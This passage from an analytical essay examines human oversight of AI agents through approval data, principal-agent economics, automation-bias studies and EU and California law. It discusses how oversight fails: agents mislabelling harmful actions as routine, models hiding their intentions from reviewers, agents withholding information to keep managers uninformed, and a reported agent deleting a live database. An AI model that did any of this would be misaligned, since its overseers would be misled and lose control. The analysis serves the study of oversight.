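Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That fits the figures, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works only if there is time, and the coding agent that deleted a company's live database in April did so in nine seconds.

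The same study looked at about a million actions by agents that other companies had built with Claude. Claude classified the actions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of the records. It classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard. A person appeared to be involved in 73%, but this is an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

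People were involved less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). Approving each step is harder when there are many, but mistakes may also be hardest to spot in these tasks. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Because only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a manager with limited time could have the agent ask her about only those, which would mean eight prompts per thousand actions. The reversible actions would still carry some risk. If mistakes are equally likely in every action but an irreversible one causes 200 times as much loss, irreversible actions account for about 62% of the expected loss and reversible ones for the remaining 38%.

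### Who decides that an action is high-stakes

A manager can review the important actions only if something picks them out for her. In Claude Code, the reviewer does this by judging each action against built-in lists from Anthropic and a plain-language description, written by the user or company, of which systems it trusts and which hold sensitive data. Until someone writes that description, the reviewer relies on rough signs, such as "prod" in a system's name, which it takes to mean the system is live.

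Anthropic, the manager and the agent each have only part of the information needed to judge the stakes. Anthropic knows which commands tend to be destructive, but not what a particular database is worth. The manager knows its value but may not recognise the command that would delete it. The agent may have the best information about what the command will do, but it is also the party proposing to run it.

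If the agent's own description of an action decides whether it gets reviewed, the approval rule relies on an unverified claim. Suppose a company reviews only the actions the agent labels high-stakes, and the agent labels 20 out of 100 harmful actions routine. A reviewer that catches 83% of the other 80 stops about 66 of the 100. Its measured miss rate is still 17%, because the measurement excludes the 20 actions it never received.

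This can happen even when the agent is honest. An agent that mistakes a shared system for a test copy will describe deleting it as harmless, and one that underestimates a bug will recommend the release.

Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, as Anthropic does, makes it harder for the agent to persuade the reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's updates, which gives it more context but also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade it. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer isn't a defence against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model might make a request that looks harmless.

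A sandbox avoids part of the problem because it stops an action at a fixed boundary, regardless of how the agent describes the action. Someone still has to put the boundary in the right place. Claude Code can draft the description of trusted systems from the project's files and its own recent commands. The user accepts or discards the whole draft before editing it. The user should read the draft as closely as any other recommendation from the agent, because the reviewer will rely on it.

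Tool makers' descriptions have limits too. Yan also tested a model that sorted tools into categories based on those descriptions. When a rule was meant to block a whole category, such as tools that delete things, the model failed to block 14% of the tools in it.

The reviewer could instead look at what an action does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reports the effects to a reviewer. If the reviewer refuses, the system restores the copy to its earlier state. One test used pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where one version was harmful and the other wasn't. The reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report and 1.0% with it. Asking a model to predict the effects also reduced harm, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

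Wu and colleagues also replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with their system. Across 682 programming tasks, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The agent and both reviewers ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, so these aren't the error rates of the product Anthropic sells. Wu and colleagues were also testing their own design.

A trial run on a copy of the system is most useful when the effects stay inside the copy. It can show that a command would email a customer, but not how the customer would respond, so someone still has to decide whether to send the email. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions instead of relying on auto mode.

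## When a recommendation settles the decision

A manager can have the right to decide and still have little influence on what happens. If she approves every release and server purchase that the agent recommends, the agent is in effect making those decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, the principal has both when she is well informed, but the agent has real authority when she isn't.

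### Why an uninformed manager approves

Suppose the manager is choosing a database supplier from a long list. The suppliers all look alike to anyone who hasn't investigated them, and some would be disastrous, so choosing none is better than choosing at random. The best one for her is worth 10. The agent proposes its own favourite, which is also the best for her 90% of the time and worth nothing to her otherwise.

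If she has investigated the suppliers, she picks the best one herself. Otherwise, she approves the agent's proposal without checking it, because she gains 9 on average by approving and nothing by refusing. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, she does so no matter how rarely her favourite matches the agent's, because the agent's favourite never harms her.

When a bad proposal can do harm, she needs to trust the agent more before approving its proposals unchecked. If a bad proposal would lose her 40, she should approve unchecked only if the agent's favourite option is also hers more than 80% of the time. If it would lose her 190, that threshold rises to 95%.

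She also chooses how much to investigate, and she has less reason to investigate when the agent is better. Let α be the probability that her favourite and the agent's are the same, and e the probability that the agent has found its favourite. Becoming informed is worth 10(1 − αe) to her. If the effort of becoming informed with probability E reduces her payoff by 10E², her best choice is E = (1 − αe)/2. The table compares two agents, using illustrative numbers.

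| | Mediocre agent | Good agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has a proposal (e) | 50% | 95% |
| Proposal is also best for her (α) | 80% | 95% |
| Manager informs herself (E) | 30% | 5% |
| Bad proposals per 100 decisions | 10 | 4.8 |
| Bad proposals approved per 100 decisions | 7 | 4.5 |

Fewer bad proposals get through with the good agent, but she catches only one in twenty of the bad proposals it makes instead of three in ten, so her right to refuse protects her less as the agent improves.

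### Her checking and the agent's effort

The agent may also have to work to find a good supplier, and that work is wasted whenever the manager investigates and chooses for herself. Suppose the agent finds its favourite with probability 0.8(1 − E), and α is again 90%. The gains below exclude the cost of the manager's checking.

| Manager informs herself | Agent has a proposal | Agent's proposal decides | Manager's average gain |
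|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 7.2 |
| 30% | 56% | 39% | 6.5 |
| 60% | 32% | 13% | 7.2 |
| 90% | 8% | 1% | 9.1 |

Even if checking takes her no effort, it is worse than never checking unless she is informed more than 61% of the time. If the two favourites coincided less than 62.5% of the time, any amount of checking would help.

This is why Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in overloading managers. A manager with too many subordinates can't interfere much, so each of them has more reason to show initiative. Promising to supervise less wouldn't have the same effect, because nobody would believe she would keep the promise.

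It isn't clear that an AI agent would respond like this. It doesn't get tired, but if its training rewards finishing tasks with little computation, it might investigate less once it learns that a person will redo the work.

An agent may also prefer to keep the manager uninformed. Suppose it knows which suppliers are worth examining and could save her a lot of work by telling her. If it tells her and she finds her own favourite, the agent gets its preferred supplier only when they favour the same one, say 80% of the time. If she stays uninformed, she follows its recommendation, and it gets its preferred supplier whenever it has found one, say 95% of the time. It therefore withholds the information. An agent with the formal right to decide wouldn't have this reason to withhold it, because she couldn't overrule the agent. As with the complementary decisions discussed earlier, the manager may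 learn more by giving up authority, but here she gives up authority over the same decision that the information concerns.

Urgency has a similar effect to overload. Suppose she has a 10% chance of finding the best supplier on each day she investigates, and the agent's proposal is right for her 80% of the time. Under Aghion and Tirole's formula (leaving out discounting), she should approve at once if the choice matters for only 30 days, but investigate for up to 50 days before approving if it matters for 90. They note that an agent whose proposal wouldn't survive an investigation might therefore delay making it, and that a late proposal can be a warning.

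### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

The model assumes that people check as much as is worthwhile and then use what they learn. In experiments, people often accept wrong recommendations and reject correct ones, sometimes in the same study.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI, and the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

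| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, as the model would predict, since they had the most information of their own. But they still chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 18% when it was right.

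Based on these rates, review by very experienced radiologists improves on accepting every suggestion only if fewer than 72% of the suggestions are right. For inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is 49%. This assumes that radiologists would behave the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, and it counts a near miss as equal to a serious error. Still, a hospital with an accurate AI can't assume that giving a human the final decision improves the result.

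Doctors may also fail to benefit from a chatbot that can outperform them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual reference materials. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. The physicians had to question the chatbot themselves, so some may never have seen the answer they needed. The result therefore doesn't separate poor use of the tool from rejection of its advice.

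The earlier experiment with Wikipedia statements does not have that problem, because participants saw the AI's assessment and still did worse than the AI alone. In the Swedish screening trial, by contrast, radiologists clearly kept real authority, since they chose not to recall most of the women with the highest scores.

A company can't tell whether the reviewer or the AI agent is deciding from their rate of agreement alone, and the same is true of approval rates for coding agents. The company also has to know how often the reviewer accepts bad proposals and refuses good ones.

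### Choosing an adviser and letting it act

People distinguish between asking an AI and authorizing it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people in the US and UK eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's party or prepare for work. Three AI advisers, built from each participant's answers to a values questionnaire, replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values, another recommended the same option for other reasons, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option.

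When participants chose which adviser they would ask, they picked the last adviser 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the one that matched both their values and the favoured option. This may mean people want advice that challenges them. But the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire rather than asking participants what they would do, so some may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation.

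Participants then considered new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates, and could turn down all the advisers. They did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about whom to let draft a message, and 38% of choices about whom to let act for them. The tasks for consulting and acting were the same, so that difference of 26 points comes from the role and not the task. (The drafting tasks were different.)

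The adviser that argued for the opposite option also no longer had an advantage. Among participants who chose an adviser, it lost 12.9 points compared with the one that matched both. This is understandable because a person can ignore a challenging recommendation but not an action the agent has already taken.

Stakes for others made little difference, as in the survey of what people would delegate. Participants refused to let any adviser act in 40% of the choices that affected other people and 37% of the more personal ones.

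The tasks in Park and colleagues' study were hypothetical, and participants never saw how the advisers would handle them. The study measured which adviser people chose but not whether they followed its advice. Someone who refuses to let an agent screen job candidates may still invite everyone it recommends, in which case the agent effectively makes the decision that person meant to keep.

### What repeated reviewing does to the reviewer

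In the model, the manager always needs the same effort to become informed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this effort grows with use of the AI, because people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to supervise it. They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. When a system can do more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when it fails.

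With the good agent in the first table, the manager informed herself in about 5% of cases. If lack of practice doubled the effort needed to check, this would fall to about 2.5%, and she would get even less practice.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe shortcuts that experienced developers may take when reviewing, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. People agree with a recommendation more readily if they see it before forming their own view. If developers train the next model on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach it to make proposals that careless reviewers accept.

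The paper argues a position and doesn't report an experiment. It draws on research about aviation, essay writing and chatbots as well as coding agents. The evidence that skills decline is stronger for some of these than for others, and it doesn't show how quickly a manager would lose the ability to check an AI agent's work. The proposed remedies include deliberate pauses at important points, rotating reviewers, and having people keep doing some of the work themselves. These take time, and the earlier table suggests that a little more checking doesn't always help. But a manager who must be able to take over when the agent fails needs the practice even if it doesn't improve today's decisions.

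### Where the law draws the line

Legislators and judges face the same problem when a rule applies only to decisions that machines make. A company could avoid such a rule by having an employee approve every output.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it for her data. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

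The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, a German court found that banks refuse consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score is low. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a bank "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody could give the applicant a proper explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to and the bank wouldn't know how the score was produced.

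In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority and SCHUFA had real authority. The ruling doesn't ban such scores outright, because the law allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by legislation, or based on explicit consent, with safeguards such as the right to contest the outcome.

The EU's AI Act uses a different test. It lists sensitive uses of AI, such as admitting students or assessing claims for public benefits, and classes systems intended for them as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions:

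- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, never qualifies.

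The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. Sorting school applications by grade level is procedural, but scoring or ranking material for the person who will assess it probably isn't. A system that supplies the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, but one that makes a specific recommendation about a case isn't. A provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to be involved, or by splitting the work into harmless tasks for linked agents that together influence the decision.

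The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July but did not change the wording of Article 6(3). It postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, which Article 6(3) doesn't cover, to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The guidelines, published in May, were still a draft for consultation.

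Under California's SB 1120 (2024), in force since January 2025, a health insurer may use AI when it reviews requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

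| Rule | What it asks | Does human approval take the system outside the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as applied in the SCHUFA case | Does the person who decides draw strongly on the output? | No, if the output almost always settles the outcome |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Is the system intended only for a minor or preparatory role? | No |
| SB 1120 | Did a qualified person decide, using the patient's own record? | Yes, if the review meets the law's requirements |

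Suppose an AI recommends whether to grant each application for a public benefit, and an official follows its recommendation 60% of the time. Under the draft guidelines, the system is high-risk because it makes a specific recommendation. Its output would be harder to call an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, at least until the official almost always followed it. The CJEU did not specify how often a recommendation must be followed to count as an automated decision.

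Each test can misclassify a case. An official who checks everything carefully will nearly always agree with an accurate system, so a test based on how often she follows it could count her own decisions as the machine's. The AI Act's test avoids this because it depends on the system's purpose, but it also covers recommendations that officials routinely overrule. SB 1120's test comes closest to depending on whether the reviewer has information of her own, but the law sets no minimum time for a review. A physician who approves a hundred recommended denials in an hour probably hasn't considered each patient's history.

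The manager of a software company can ask the same questions about the decisions she believes she has kept for herself, though none of these rules determines who should buy the company's servers.

### Keeping a decision in practice

The reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the agent's recommendation. She could look at the traffic data and write down her own estimate before opening the recommendation. To test whether she notices errors, a colleague could add some recommendations known to be wrong, in a setting where approving them has no effect. If she approved all of ten such recommendations, her true rate of catching these errors would probably be below about 26%.

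She also needs time to review the recommendations. If she gets 40 a day, each takes half an hour, and she has four hours, she can review eight. If she approves the other 32 unread, she has in effect delegated them without the limits she would have set had she done so openly. A good cap on the agent's purchases loses her less than approving them unread, so she should delegate those 32 with limits and spend her time on the eight where her review helps most. If her review makes the choices worse, as it would for most of the radiologists with a reasonably accurate AI, she should delegate those eight too.

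Finally, she needs an alternative she can choose, which she lacks if the agent's shortlist has left out the good ones. Suppose she can stay with the current database supplier, which is worth 5 to her. If the agent's favourite is right for her 90% of the time, she would still approve it unchecked, because approving is worth 9 to her on average. The alternative helps only if she learns that this proposal is one of the bad ones. She then gains 5 by refusing it, provided that the current contract outlasts her review.
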